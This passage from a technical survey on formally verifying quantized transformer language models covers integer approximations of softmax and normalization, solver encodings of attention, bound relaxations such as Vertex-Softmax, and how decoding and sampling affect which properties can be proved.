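| I-BERT, weights | 59 | 40 | 27 |
| Real softmax × 128 | 59.27 | 40.73 | 28.00 |

The differences change the weighted sum in the next step. With the value codes 100, −100 and 0, the sum is 1,400 under I-ViT and 1,900 under I-BERT. An exponential table built by F_O's rule for the same scale would contain 1,024, 704 and 484, and the ratios between these entries differ from those in both other schemes.

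Newer designs add more approximations of softmax and GELU. *QUARK* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the division from softmax by subtracting a logarithm inside the exponential, and replaces GELU with max(0, x) for inputs beyond ±2.4. Each approximation has its own outputs, so a proof about a model that uses one does not carry over to a model with the same weights that uses another.

### Details that change the function

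A scheme's name may not fully identify the function either. For I-ViT, Li and Gu require only that M be sufficiently large, and changing M from 20 to 10 changes the weights in the example to 56, 42 and 26.

I-ViT's square root shows the same problem. I-ViT uses nearly the same iteration as I-BERT but always runs it ten times, so that it takes constant time. For n = 15, the values alternate between 3 and 4 forever. I-BERT stops at 3, which is √15 rounded down, while I-ViT's tenth iteration gives 4. The same can happen for any n that is one less than a perfect square.

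Published pseudocode can also be incomplete or wrong. I-LLM's algorithms call an integer division that the paper does not define, and the line for the variance squares the sum of the entries instead of summing their squares. For the row (3, −3), this gives 0 instead of 18. QUARK's softmax formula takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials, but its pseudocode takes the logarithm of the summed inputs. The software presumably implements these operations correctly, so a verifier has to work from the software instead.

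The width of the integers matters most. Zhang, He and Zhang (2023), in *Practical Edge Kernels for Integer-Only Vision Transformers Under Post-Training Quantization*, point out that I-BERT's software simulates integer operations in floating point. They implemented its formulas in real 32-bit integers and tested them in a small image classifier that was originally right 79.51% of the time. Replacing only the softmax or only the layer normalization reduced this to 0.1%, and replacing only GELU reduced it to 0.14%. In GELU, 92% of the results overflowed or were lost in a division that rounded to zero. The same softmax was accurate in 64-bit integers, so its failure was caused by the integer width, not the polynomial.

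Zhang, He and Zhang solved this by first rounding the inputs to fewer bits and working out how large each result could become. With b-bit inputs, the polynomial for the exponential needs at most 2b + 3 bits, or 19 for 8-bit inputs. GELU needs about 3b + 1, so 10-bit inputs just fit in 32 bits. With these limits, the classifier reached 78.5%. A proof about I-BERT's formulas that assumed unlimited integers would have been correct, but it would not have applied to the 32-bit version, which hardly ever gave the right label.

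### What an exact encoding has to contain

Approximation error is a separate problem from the difficulty of encoding the integer operations. If the deployed model is the integer version, I-BERT's error of 0.018 in GELU does not affect the proof, because the verifier does not compare the integer GELU with the real-valued one. The error matters only when transferring the result to the floating-point original, which requires bounding the effect of every such error through every layer.

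Li and Gu found that replacing their GELU with I-BERT's polynomial lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 0.86 percentage points. *I-Segmenter* (2025), a paper on a model that labels the individual pixels of an image, reports that I-ViT's GELU is too far from the real function for quantization to work well, with or without retraining. Neither result makes the function easier or harder to verify, but accuracy still decides whether anyone would deploy the model.

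Encoding cost depends on what the operations do to unknown integers.

| Operation | Exact condition | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Round A after a fixed shift by k | 0 ≤ A + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏy < 2ᵏ | yes |
| Look up one number in a table | one switch for each step of the table | yes |
| Take the maximum m of a row | m ≥ sⱼ for every j, and m = sⱼ for some j | yes, with a switch for each score |
| Divide A by a sum D, rounding down | y · D ≤ A < (y + 1) · D | no |
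| Take the square root of n, rounding down | y² ≤ n < (y + 1)² | no |

With a static scale, I-BERT's polynomial, I-ViT's straight line and F_O's correctly rounded exponential can each be written as a list of integers, so the formula that produced the list makes no difference to an integer linear program. The number of times the value changes along the list matters more than the list's length. F_O's exponential table has 8.4 million entries, but they never increase and take at most 1,025 different values, so QVIP's construction would need at most 1,025 switches. Tight bounds on the scores would remove most of those. I-LLM's exponential is harder because its result depends on the scale as well as the code, so a verifier would need a separate list for every possible scale.

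SiLU in F_O is also a single-input table, with 32,769 entries. The difficulty is the number of lookups, which is 27,648 per token in each layer, or about 1.8 million over 64 layers. The small MNIST classifier, by comparison, has 106 neurons in total.

The maximum is linear but adds many cases. For the last token of a 4,096-token prompt, any of 4,096 scores could be the largest in each attention head. The scores are products of queries and keys, and a solver has to handle those multiplications first.

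Division by an input-dependent sum is the first operation here that an integer linear program cannot express directly, since y and D are both unknown. F_O's reciprocal table replaces the division with a lookup, but F_O then multiplies the result by the weighted sum of the values. Both factors depend on the prompt, so the problem remains. I-ViT's division has the same structure.

A verifier of I-BERT can skip the square root's iterations and use the condition in the table, because I-BERT always returns the rounded-down root. This shortcut would be unsound for I-ViT, which returns 4 instead of 3 for n = 15. A verifier of I-ViT has to encode all ten iterations, each with a division by an unknown, or prove which values of n give a different result.

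RMSNorm in F_O needs no iteration. Each square depends on one 8-bit code, so it fits in a small table, and the sum of the squares is then linear in the table outputs. For a row of 5,120 codes, the exponent e has at most 14 possible values. The last step, which multiplies every code by μ, is the hard part. Qwen2.5-32B normalizes each token's row 129 times, twice in each layer and once at the end, so each token requires about 660,000 products of two unknowns.

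Bit-vector solvers accept all of these operations, including division. For these solvers, the choice of formula matters if the encoding uses the formula itself instead of a table. I-ViT's exponential is less accurate than I-BERT's but simpler to encode, because it needs only shifts and additions once the scale is fixed, while I-BERT's squares an unknown.

### Inputs on which F_O is undefined

F_O is a partial function, which means that it has no output for some inputs. Most of its operations cannot leave their range, because they clip or because the program chooses an exponent at which everything fits. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg lists three conditions that the number formats do not guarantee:

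- The input to SiLU must lie between −2¹⁴ and 2¹⁴.
- The shifts after the attention output and after the feed-forward block's last matrix must lie between −16 and 24, where a negative shift moves the bits left.
- After a left shift, the result must still fit in 24 bits.

Qwen3 models add a condition for their extra normalization of queries and keys, and mixture-of-experts models add two more.

Solberg searched 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text for inputs that violate these conditions. The text consisted of the WikiText-2 test set, 1,319 mathematics prompts and 2,000 prompts from a general knowledge test. He also tried 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens designed to provoke violations, including a single repeated token, random tokens, random digits and repeated phrases in the style of prompt injections. F_O was defined on every input for Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models.

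This is good evidence that ordinary users will not run into the problem, but weak evidence that no prompt can cause it. The scan covered only tokens in prompts, not generated ones, and nobody used the weights to search for a bad input, which Solberg notes an adversary could do. In an earlier version, seven tokens in one Qwen3 model and two in the other made F_O undefined when they came first in a prompt, because their rows were unusually small. Solberg fixed this by limiting certain exponents, which left all other rows unchanged.

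The conversion program already rules out some possible failures for every input. The shift that produces queries, keys and values has an upper limit, which the program compares with the largest exponent that normalization can produce. It then requantizes any column of weights that could exceed the limit. In Qwen2.5-32B, this affected 134 of 458,752 columns.

A similar argument might work for SiLU. Its input is a normalized row multiplied by a column of constant weights. Apart from rounding, the length of a normalized row cannot exceed a fixed value, so the input can be no larger than that value times the length of the column, whatever the prompt. However, Solberg set the range only 25% above the largest input seen during calibration, so the worst-case bound may well exceed it. In that case, a designer could clip the input to SiLU, as F_O already does for queries and keys. This would define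 the missing outputs without changing any existing ones, but it would add two cases to each lookup.

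## Encoding attention for a solver

The fourth condition for exact verification is that every product has a constant weight as a factor. Attention violates this condition because it multiplies queries by keys and then softmax weights by values, none of which are constant. Integer runtimes such as Karim's tritify define these operations exactly, but a solver still has to handle products of two variables.

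The gate in the feed-forward block also breaks this condition, but its two factors always come from the same token. Attention sums many products whose factors usually come from different tokens.

### A head with two tokens

The smallest useful example is a head with two numbers in each query, key and value, computing its output for the second of two tokens. The query is (q₁, q₂). The first token has the key (a₁, a₂) and the value (c₁, c₂), and the second has the key (b₁, b₂) and the value (d₁, d₂). All of these are integers that depend on the input. The head's constraints are

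s₁ = q₁·a₁ + q₂·a₂

s₂ = q₁·b₁ + q₂·b₂

m = max(s₁, s₂)

e₁ = T(m − s₁), e₂ = T(m − s₂)

D = e₁ + e₂

y₁·D ≤ e₁·c₁ + e₂·d₁ < (y₁ + 1)·D

y₂·D ≤ e₁·c₂ + e₂·d₂ < (y₂ + 1)·D

T is a table of exponentials. Here T(g) is 64 · 2^(−g/2), rounded to the nearest integer, so the exponential halves for every two points a score falls below the maximum. The last two lines divide by D and round down.

With the query (3, −1) and the keys (2, 1) and (1, 2), the scores are 5 and 1. The exponentials are 64 and 16, so the softmax weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With values (10, −4) and (−5, 6), the output is (7, −2).

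The constraints contain ten bilinear terms: four in the scores, four in the weighted sums, and y₁·D and y₂·D in the division. The first token adds none, because it can attend only to itself and its output is its value. In general, a token that attends to n tokens in a head of dimension d adds 2dn + d bilinear terms. For the last token of a 4,096-token prompt in Qwen2.5-32B, that is about a million per head.

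The encoding has fewer products of two variables if most of the prompt is constant. If only the first token can change, the query and the second token's key and value are known numbers, and four of the ten products remain. This helps only in the first layer. In later layers, the second token's row also depends on the first token, so all ten products return.

### Products in an integer linear program

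An integer linear program cannot contain the product q₁·a₁ directly, but it can encode the product exactly because both factors are integers in a known range. The researcher writes q₁ in binary, multiplies a₁ by each bit and its power of two, and adds the results. *PolySAT* (2024), which describes a method for bit-vector problems in the solver Z3, uses the same expansion as a last resort.

The product of one bit z and a number a between L and U becomes a new variable w with four inequalities:

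L·z ≤ w ≤ U·z

a − U·(1 − z) ≤ w ≤ a − L·(1 − z)

The first line forces w to be 0 when z is 0, and the second forces w to equal a when z is 1. A product of two 8-bit codes therefore requires eight new variables and 32 inequalities.

This encoding is exact, but the bounds on a product stay loose until the optimizer has fixed most of the bits. Optimizers compute their bounds by temporarily letting yes-or-no variables take fractional values. If a can range from 0 to 10, then when z is ½ and a is 5, the inequalities allow w to be anything from 0 to 5.

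### Products in a bit-vector solver

An SMT solver for bit-vectors accepts q₁·a₁ as written. It translates the formula into a circuit of single-bit operations, a step called bit-blasting, and passes the circuit to a SAT solver, which decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies it. Multiplying two unknown 8-bit codes takes 64 AND gates, one for each pair of bits, and a grid of adders to sum the results.

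SAT solvers are notoriously bad at multiplication. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, reports that bit-blasting usually works well for additions and comparisons, but performance collapses when a formula requires substantial reasoning about multiplication. On a set of multiplier problems submitted to the 2025 SAT Competition, the modern solver Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat. According to *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2017), no technique known in 2016 could prove xy = yx from the bit-level formula for numbers wider than 16 bits, or x(y + z) = xy + xz for numbers wider than 12 bits.

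There is now a partial theoretical explanation. When a standard SAT solver finds that a formula has no solution, it has implicitly built a proof by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into a third. The solver cannot finish faster than the length of the shortest such proof allows. Liew proved that for the identity (xy)z = x(yz) on n-bit numbers, with the usual multiplier circuits, every resolution proof has a size of at least

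2^(Ω((n / log n)^(1/4)))

where Ω hides a constant factor. Better search heuristics therefore cannot prevent exponential growth. The other two identities do have proofs of polynomial size, on the order of n⁶ log n steps, but solvers failed to find them in experiments, and Liew considers them too long to be practical.

Attention needs identities like these. In the worked head, the softmax weights depend only on the difference between the scores, which is

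s₁ − s₂ = q₁·(a₁ − b₁) + q₂·(a₂ − b₂)

The formula contains four separate products, and getting from those to this expression requires the distributive law x(y + z) = xy + xz.

However, the theorem does not imply that any particular attention property is hard to verify. It concerns a different identity, and its constants give no concrete lower bound even at 64 bits. The codes in attention are also narrow. Two 8-bit codes have only 65,536 possible combinations, so a single product is easy for a solver. Values computed later are wider. In Solberg's integer model, for example, a weighted sum over 4,096 tokens can need 30 bits. But the main difficulty is probably that thousands of products share factors.

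Other methods avoid bit-blasting. Beame and Liew cite work that used computer algebra to verify 64-bit multipliers in under ten minutes, but proving that a circuit multiplies correctly is a different task from bounding a sum of products over a range of inputs. Some solvers reason about whole numbers instead of bits, but Liew notes that every major solver falls back on bit-blasting when this fails.

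### An exact encoding with quadratic constraints

Some optimizers accept products of unknowns, which allows the verification problem to be written as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP). In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used an MIQCP to verify small real-valued transformers exactly.

The encoded transformer uses sparsemax instead of softmax because quadratic constraints cannot express an exponential. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen to make the weights add up to 1. The scores 0.75, 0.375 and 0 get weights of about 0.69, 0.31 and 0, compared with 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22 under softmax. Yes-or-no variables sort the scores and mark which ones exceed the threshold, and a quadratic constraint expresses the division used to compute the threshold. The transformer's layer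 normalization also omits division by the standard deviation, because that division makes the bounds loose.

The network predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane, based on ten time steps of 14 measurements each. It had one layer, two attention heads of dimension 4, and about 1,600 neurons. Only the last time step of the input could vary, but the program still contained about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

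The optimizer searched for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. On five samples, it took an average of 2,367 seconds and explored 9.3 million subproblems. Some runs stopped at a limit of about an hour, so the average understates the time needed to finish. Liao and colleagues then computed tighter bounds on the sparsemax weights and searched outward from the original input in thin shells. These changes reduced the average to 223 seconds, and the slowest run took 644.

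The transformer was more accurate than a feed-forward network of similar size, at 98.3% against 97.5%, but it was less robust. Five networks of each kind were trained and checked exactly on 20 inputs per network. The feed-forward networks were robust in all 100 checks and the transformers in only 69.

This method is exact for real arithmetic but not for a quantized network. Quantization would add a rounding step to every operation, but it would also remove the reason for using sparsemax, because an integer exponential is a finite table that binary variables can represent exactly. The other non-linear operations in the worked example are maximums and products, so an MIQCP can express an integer softmax head exactly.

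Using integers also makes the search finite. Once the optimizer fixes q₁, q₁·a₁ is linear. If q₁ and q₂ can each take three values, nine cases are enough to make both scores linear. A head of dimension 128 would have 3¹²⁸ cases, or about 10⁶¹.

### Bounding products with planes

Most work on verifying transformers uses relaxations, which are sound for real arithmetic but incomplete. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first such verifier. If x lies between l₁ and u₁, and y between l₂ and u₂, they use the bounds

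xy ≥ l₂·x + l₁·y − l₁·l₂

xy ≤ u₂·x + l₁·y − l₁·u₂

The lower bound follows from multiplying out (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0, and the upper bound from (x − l₁)(u₂ − y) ≥ 0. Suppose q₁ lies between 2 and 4 and a₁ between 1 and 3. At the midpoint, q₁ = 3 and a₁ = 2, the product is 6 and the bounds are 5 and 7. At q₁ = 4 and a₁ = 3, the product is 12 but the lower bound is only 8.

Each bound is a plane, so the verifier can carry it through later layers as a linear expression in the input, which preserves some of the correlations that plain intervals lose. Shi and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that decide whether a review is positive, with up to three layers and 256 numbers per token. They let the vector for one word move in any direction and computed how far it could go with the label guaranteed not to change. The table gives averages for ten Yelp reviews.

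| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with planes | Distance to a word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The true safe distance lies between the last two columns. The planes are far better than intervals, but they certify 48% of the upper limit with one layer and only 7% with three. On a set of film reviews, they certify 69% and 29%. Shi and colleagues did not try large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

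*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) introduced DeepT, which represents each activation as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, so it can track how related activations vary together. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues report certified distances 28 times as large as the previous state of the art. They also certified long texts in which any word could be replaced by a synonym. Trying every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

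Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, judge that DeepT is faster than the method of Shi and colleagues but not tighter. Shi and colleagues tested several versions of their method, so the two comparisons may not use the same version.

Huang and colleagues improved the planes themselves. Each plane has a counterpart that touches the product at the opposite corner:

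xy ≥ u₂·x + u₁·y − u₁·u₂

In the example, this bound is exact at q₁ = 4 and a₁ = 3, where it gives 12, but it gives −2 at q₁ = 2 and a₁ = 1, where the product is 2. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a lower bound, so the verifier can choose, for each product, the weighting that best helps to prove the property. Huang and colleagues use gradient descent to find good weightings. On a three-layer Yelp model, this raised the average certified distance from 0.130 to 0.142, but checking one distance took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 before. Their models, which they call BERT-like, were much smaller than BERT, with at most three layers and 256 numbers per token.

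Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, derived the same family of planes in a different way. They tested their method on models with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. It hardly helped with one layer, but with six it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the original planes did. Using the higher of the two lower planes at every point would be tighter still, but Liu and colleagues point out that the number of planes would then grow exponentially as the verifier moved through the network.

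### The vertex theorem for softmax

Softmax also loosens the bounds. Earlier verifiers bound each softmax weight separately and then multiply the bounds by the values. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the linear bounds on the weights with tighter curved ones. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact minimum of the weighted average without bounding each weight.

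Suppose a verifier knows an interval for each of K scores, and the values c₁ to c_K are constants. If yⱼ is the exponential of score j, the head's output is

(c₁y₁ + … + c_K·y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K)

With every exponential except yᵢ held constant, the output has the form (cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + B). Its derivative has the same sign as cᵢB − A, which does not depend on yᵢ. The output therefore rises, falls or stays constant over the whole range of yᵢ, so its lowest value occurs at one end. Applying this to each score in turn shows that the minimum lies at a vertex, where every score is at one end of its interval.

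The verifier has to check only K + 1 of the 2^K vertices. The average is lowest when the tokens with the smallest values have high scores and the rest have low scores, so once the tokens are sorted by value, only the cutoff between the two groups is unknown.

If the query in the worked head is (2, −2), (3, −1) or (4, 0), with the same keys and values as before, the scores are (2, −2), (5, 1) or (8, 4), respectively. So s₁ lies between 2 and 8, and s₂ between −2 and 4. The first output averages the values 10 and −5.

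| Scores at their upper end | s₁ | s₂ | First output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | −2 | 7 |
| Second token only | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The bound is 0, and no method that uses only the intervals can prove a higher one. But the actual output is 7 for all three queries, because the two scores rise together and always differ by 4. The vertex that gives 0 combines s₁ from one query with s₂ from another.

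A verifier can also lose precision by bounding scores and values separately. Suppose one input gives the first token a score of 5 and a value of 10, and another gives it a score of 1 and a value of 25. The second token has a score of 1 and a value of −5 in both cases. If the weights are proportional to the scores, the outputs are 7.5 and 10, but a verifier with separate ranges must also allow a score of 1 with a value of 10, which gives 2.5. In a small diagnostic test by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, loose bounds on the values caused about three-quarters of the gap that remained after the softmax step was made exact.

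They added the method to CROWN, a standard verifier that propagates linear bounds, and tested it on image classifiers that treat patches of the image as tokens. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.02 is about five grey levels out of 256.

| Task | Allowed change | Certified by CROWN | Certified with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
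| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, all ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with feed-forward block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, with feed-forward block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The MNIST rows count only images that the network classifies correctly, while the last two rows count all images. The Fashion-MNIST network classified 70.8% of images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 34.6%, which limits how many the verifier could certify. The large gains are all on the task with two digits. With ten classes, most images remain uncertified, even though these networks have only one attention layer and no layer normalization.

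The method is fast, at least on small attention blocks. In one setting with 24 trials, it certified 62.5% of them in about 0.03 seconds each. A branch-and-bound search, which repeatedly splits the input range, certified 50% and averaged 268 seconds.

### Making the bounds sound for integer arithmetic

These relaxations apply to real-valued networks, but much of the method also works for quantized ones. The planes can stay the same, because a bound that holds for all real numbers in a range also holds for the integers in it. To account for rounding, the verifier can widen its bounds by half a quantization step, as CoMPAQt does for feed-forward networks.

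The vertex theorem needs only a small change for a quantized head. Its proof uses the ranges of the exponentials, whose endpoints are now integers. The verifier has to derive these ranges from each score's distance to the row's maximum, because the table takes that distance as its input. In the worked head, e₁ lies between 32 and 64 and e₂ between 2 and 64, and the minimum is still 0. Rounding the quotient down cannot reverse the order of two outputs, so the verifier can round the bound down too. If a model multiplies by a tabulated reciprocal instead of dividing, as Solberg's does, the verifier also has to bound the table's error.

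The verifier's own rounding also matters. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove their theorems in real arithmetic but computed their certified rates in ordinary floating point. Their version of the softmax step that always rounds in the safe direction passed all 361 of their checks, but they did not extend this to the whole verifier. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describes a similar precaution for sums, which is to replace each term with the next representable number.

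Another approach is to verify the real-valued network with some margin and prove that the quantized one stays within it. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) gives a bound for one attention head. If queries and keys have lengths of at most B_Q and B_K, and quantization moves them by at most η_Q and η_K, each score changes by at most

(η_Q·(B_K + η_K) + B_Q·η_K) / √d

where d is the dimension of the head. If every entry of the query (3, −1) and the key (2, 1) can be off by half a step, this allows the score of 5 to change by 4.3 before the division by √d. The largest change that can actually occur is 3.5. The bound is reasonably tight for one score, but the resulting error enters the next layer as a larger η.

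Normalization is a bigger problem. Shi et al., Liao et al., and Liu et al. all verified models whose layer normalization does not divide by the standard deviation. Shi et al. found that models trained this way had comparable accuracy, so new models could omit the division. But Qwen2.5-32B was trained with RMSNorm, so a verifier would have to bound RMSNorm's division at every layer, and dynamic scales would add further cases.

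Nobody appears to have combined these pieces into a verifier for quantized transformers, and Huang and colleagues mention the idea only as future research. A sound verifier looks achievable, but its bounds may be too loose to prove anything. CoMPAQt, which uses half-step bands, already gives weak guarantees for 8-bit feed-forward networks. Verifying a quantized transformer would require these bands as well as the planes, which lost most of their strength after three layers even in real arithmetic.

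## Prompts, autoregressive decoding and the properties that can be stated

The fifth condition for exact verification is that the property can be stated and the set of inputs is manageable. For a language model, this means deciding which prompts a claim covers and what must be true of a reply that may be hundreds of tokens long.

### Sets of prompts

Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so there are 152,064¹⁰ ≈ 6.6 × 10⁵¹ possible prompts of ten tokens. Because this number is finite, any property that a program can check for one prompt can be decided for all of them by running the model on each. At a billion prompts per second, that would take about 2 × 10³⁵ years. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves a general version of this for transformers that accept or reject a text. Limiting the text's length or using fixed-width arithmetic makes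 such questions decidable, but they remain hard.

Exhaustive testing works for the shortest prompts. Solberg ran every vocabulary entry of two Qwen3 models as a one-token prompt to check that the integer function always has an output, which proves this property for prompts of that length. A large operator could perhaps run all 23 billion two-token prompts, but there are 3.5 quadrillion three-token prompts.

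QVIP routinely verifies sets of about 10³⁷⁴ images, roughly as many as there are prompts of 72 tokens, so the number of prompts alone does not make the problem hard. QVIP can handle sets this large because each pixel stays in a narrow range. Tokens have no comparable ranges, since two tokens with neighbouring numbers can have completely different embeddings.

Writing down the set of prompts is easy. A solver can have one switch per vocabulary entry at each position, with exactly one of them on. Each number in the embedding is then

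xᵢ = v₁·E₁ᵢ + v₂·E₂ᵢ + … + v₁₅₂₀₆₄·E₁₅₂₀₆₄,ᵢ

which is linear because the embedding table E is constant. Ten positions need about 1.5 million switches. But while every token is still possible, each of the 5,120 numbers can lie anywhere between its smallest and largest value in the whole table. Bounds that start this wide are unlikely to prove anything 64 layers later.

Verifiers for text therefore use smaller sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues, for example, certify a ball around a word's vector. Nearly all the vectors in the ball belong to no token, so most of the certificate concerns inputs that no text can produce. It covers another word only if that word's vector lies in the ball.

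Word-substitution sets, like the synonym sets that Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues certified, contain only real texts. Five options for each of 20 words give 5²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴ texts and need only 100 switches to encode. However, such a set leaves out rephrased sentences and even the same sentence with an extra word at the front. A user trying to get a harmful reply can write anything, so a guarantee against that user would have to cover all prompts up to some length.

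A realistic compromise is a fixed template with a few free fields, such as a form that a program fills in. The activations at every token before the first free field are constant in every layer, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

### How one changed token changes the rest

Greedy decoding is a loop. If x is the prompt, the model chooses

y₁ = top token of F(x)

y₂ = top token of F(x, y₁)

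y₃ = top token of F(x, y₁, y₂)

and so on, until it produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. If two tokens nearly tie at one step, a tiny numerical change can swap them, and every later step then reads a different text.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same unquantized models in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit floating-point formats. Between 49% and 100% of the replies differed, depending on the model and task. With one small model, 59 of 100 replies to mathematics problems differed. At the first difference, the top token's median lead over the second was about 0.00001, and the lead was exactly zero in 30 of the 59 cases. In the replies that agreed, the median lead was 5.9.

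Exact ties are therefore common enough that a formal definition needs a rule for breaking them. Solberg's integer function returns the tied token with the smallest number.

Requiring identical text is much stricter than requiring an equally good answer. On a set of programming tasks, only 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies matched token for token, but the programs had the same pass/fail result in 97.6% of cases. In mathematics, 19% of the same model's answers changed between right and wrong.

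Higher precision reduces divergence between runs under different configurations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model and found that over 90% of the examples diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit floating point.

Quantization changes the logits more than a switch between 16-bit formats does. To measure its effect at each position separately, researchers feed the same fixed text to the original and quantized models, a method called teacher forcing, and compare their top tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 124 differences in 6,531 tokens for a quantized version of Qwen3-8B designed to stay very close to the original. The table compares this with results from Solberg and Chen, but only the rough sizes are comparable because the texts and models differ.

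| Versions compared | Model | Positions with a different top token |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit and near-lossless quantization | Qwen3-8B | 1.9% |
| 16-bit and 8-bit floats | Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% |
| 16-bit and 8-bit integers (SmoothQuant) | Qwen2.5-32B | 6.1% |
| 16-bit and Solberg's integer function | Qwen2.5-32B | 13.7% |
| Two kernels for the same 8-bit model | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.7% |

Even at the smallest of these rates, 1.9% of positions, a reply of 100 tokens would stay the same only about 15% of the time if differences occurred independently. In the last row, replacing one correct kernel with another changed about as many tokens as 8-bit quantization did. Chen found that these changes were concentrated where the top token's lead was small. Among the tenth of positions with the smallest leads, 34% changed, and none changed where the lead was above about 9.

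Quantizing a small model to 4 bits can change many of its answers. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B gave a different answer from the 16-bit model on 5.0% of multiple-choice questions, while a 4-bit version differed from the 8-bit one on 50.6%. Quantization can also change important tokens. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that a 3-bit AWQ model and its original differed most at words such as "Wait" and "But", which affect whether the model continues a line of reasoning.

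A proof about the 16-bit model's replies therefore says little about the quantized model's replies beyond the first few tokens.

### A whole reply in one pass

In a deterministic, causal model, the logits at a position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so one teacher-forced pass over the prompt and the reply gives the same logits as decoding token by token. A reply of 100 tokens therefore doesn't make verification 100 times as large, even though the loop runs the model once per generated token. Solberg's proof of inference relies on this equivalence.

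Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, numbered 1 to 3, and the reply is 2, 1, 3, where 3 is the stop token. With ties going to the smallest number, the model produces this reply exactly when

after the prompt: z₂ > z₁ and z₂ ≥ z₃

after reading 2: z₁ ≥ z₂ and z₁ ≥ z₃

after reading 1: z₃ > z₁ and z₃ > z₂

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the logits at that position. These conditions are linear in the logits. With the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-32B, there are 152,063 of them for each generated token. The pass does not have to include the final 3, because the model never reads it.

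Encoding a ten-token prompt with a 100-token reply takes 109 positions, or 5,950 if every step gets a fresh copy of the model. A claim about only the first token of the reply needs ten positions, so covering the full reply makes most of the encoding about 11 times as large. Attention grows faster, from 55 query–key pairs per head to 5,995. Generated tokens add as much to the encoding as the same number of extra prompt tokens.

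The difficulty of verification depends on the claim. One claim is that every prompt in a set leads to exactly the same reply y, such as a fixed refusal. The tokens of y are then constants, so the solver can check each position separately. At each position, it looks for a prompt in the set that, followed by the earlier tokens of y, makes the model choose a different next token. If no such prompt exists for any position, the claim holds.

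Claims about replies that can vary are harder to prove. To prove that no reply contains a certain token, the solver has to treat the reply as unknown too, and each reply token depends on the output of all 64 layers at the previous position. In a 100-token reply, information can pass through 6,400 layers in a row.

Choosing a token can make verification easier or harder. If the bounds prove that the same token is always chosen, its embedding is known exactly, and the looseness of the logit bounds does not carry into the next step. If either of two tokens could be chosen, the solver has to follow both, and two possibilities at each of 100 steps would give 2¹⁰⁰ replies. The near-ties that make replies diverge therefore also force the verifier to split its search.

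The solver could drop the requirement that each earlier token have the highest score, and consider every possible beginning of a reply. This would be sound, but it would often fail to prove true claims, because almost any token can have the highest score after an unlikely beginning.

### Sampling

Sampling does not break the one-pass form if the random numbers are fixed. Solberg's integer function gives each token a whole-number weight,

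p = round(2¹² · e^(−g/T))

where g is the distance of the token's logit below the highest one and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A random number then selects a token in proportion to these weights. The condition that it selects y is a pair of inequalities on the sums of the weights.

The random numbers come from a seed that depends on a cryptographic hash of the prompt, which a solver can't practically invert. The solver can instead allow any random numbers, so that the claim covers every possible draw. Rounding makes a token's p zero when its g is more than about 9T, so the function can never sample that token. The claim "this token is never sampled" can therefore be true of the integer model. In real arithmetic, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the claim would always be false unless the program removed unlikely tokens first.

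The drawback is that any token within 9T of the top can come next, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. Because of this, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, and Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, instead ask how likely one given prompt is to get a bad reply.

### Quantized caches

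During decoding, a program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so that each step processes only the newest token. The cache becomes large for long texts, and many systems quantize it. *OScaR* (2026) explains that keys have outliers in particular channels, while values are more even. Many methods therefore give each key channel its own scale, which several tokens share.

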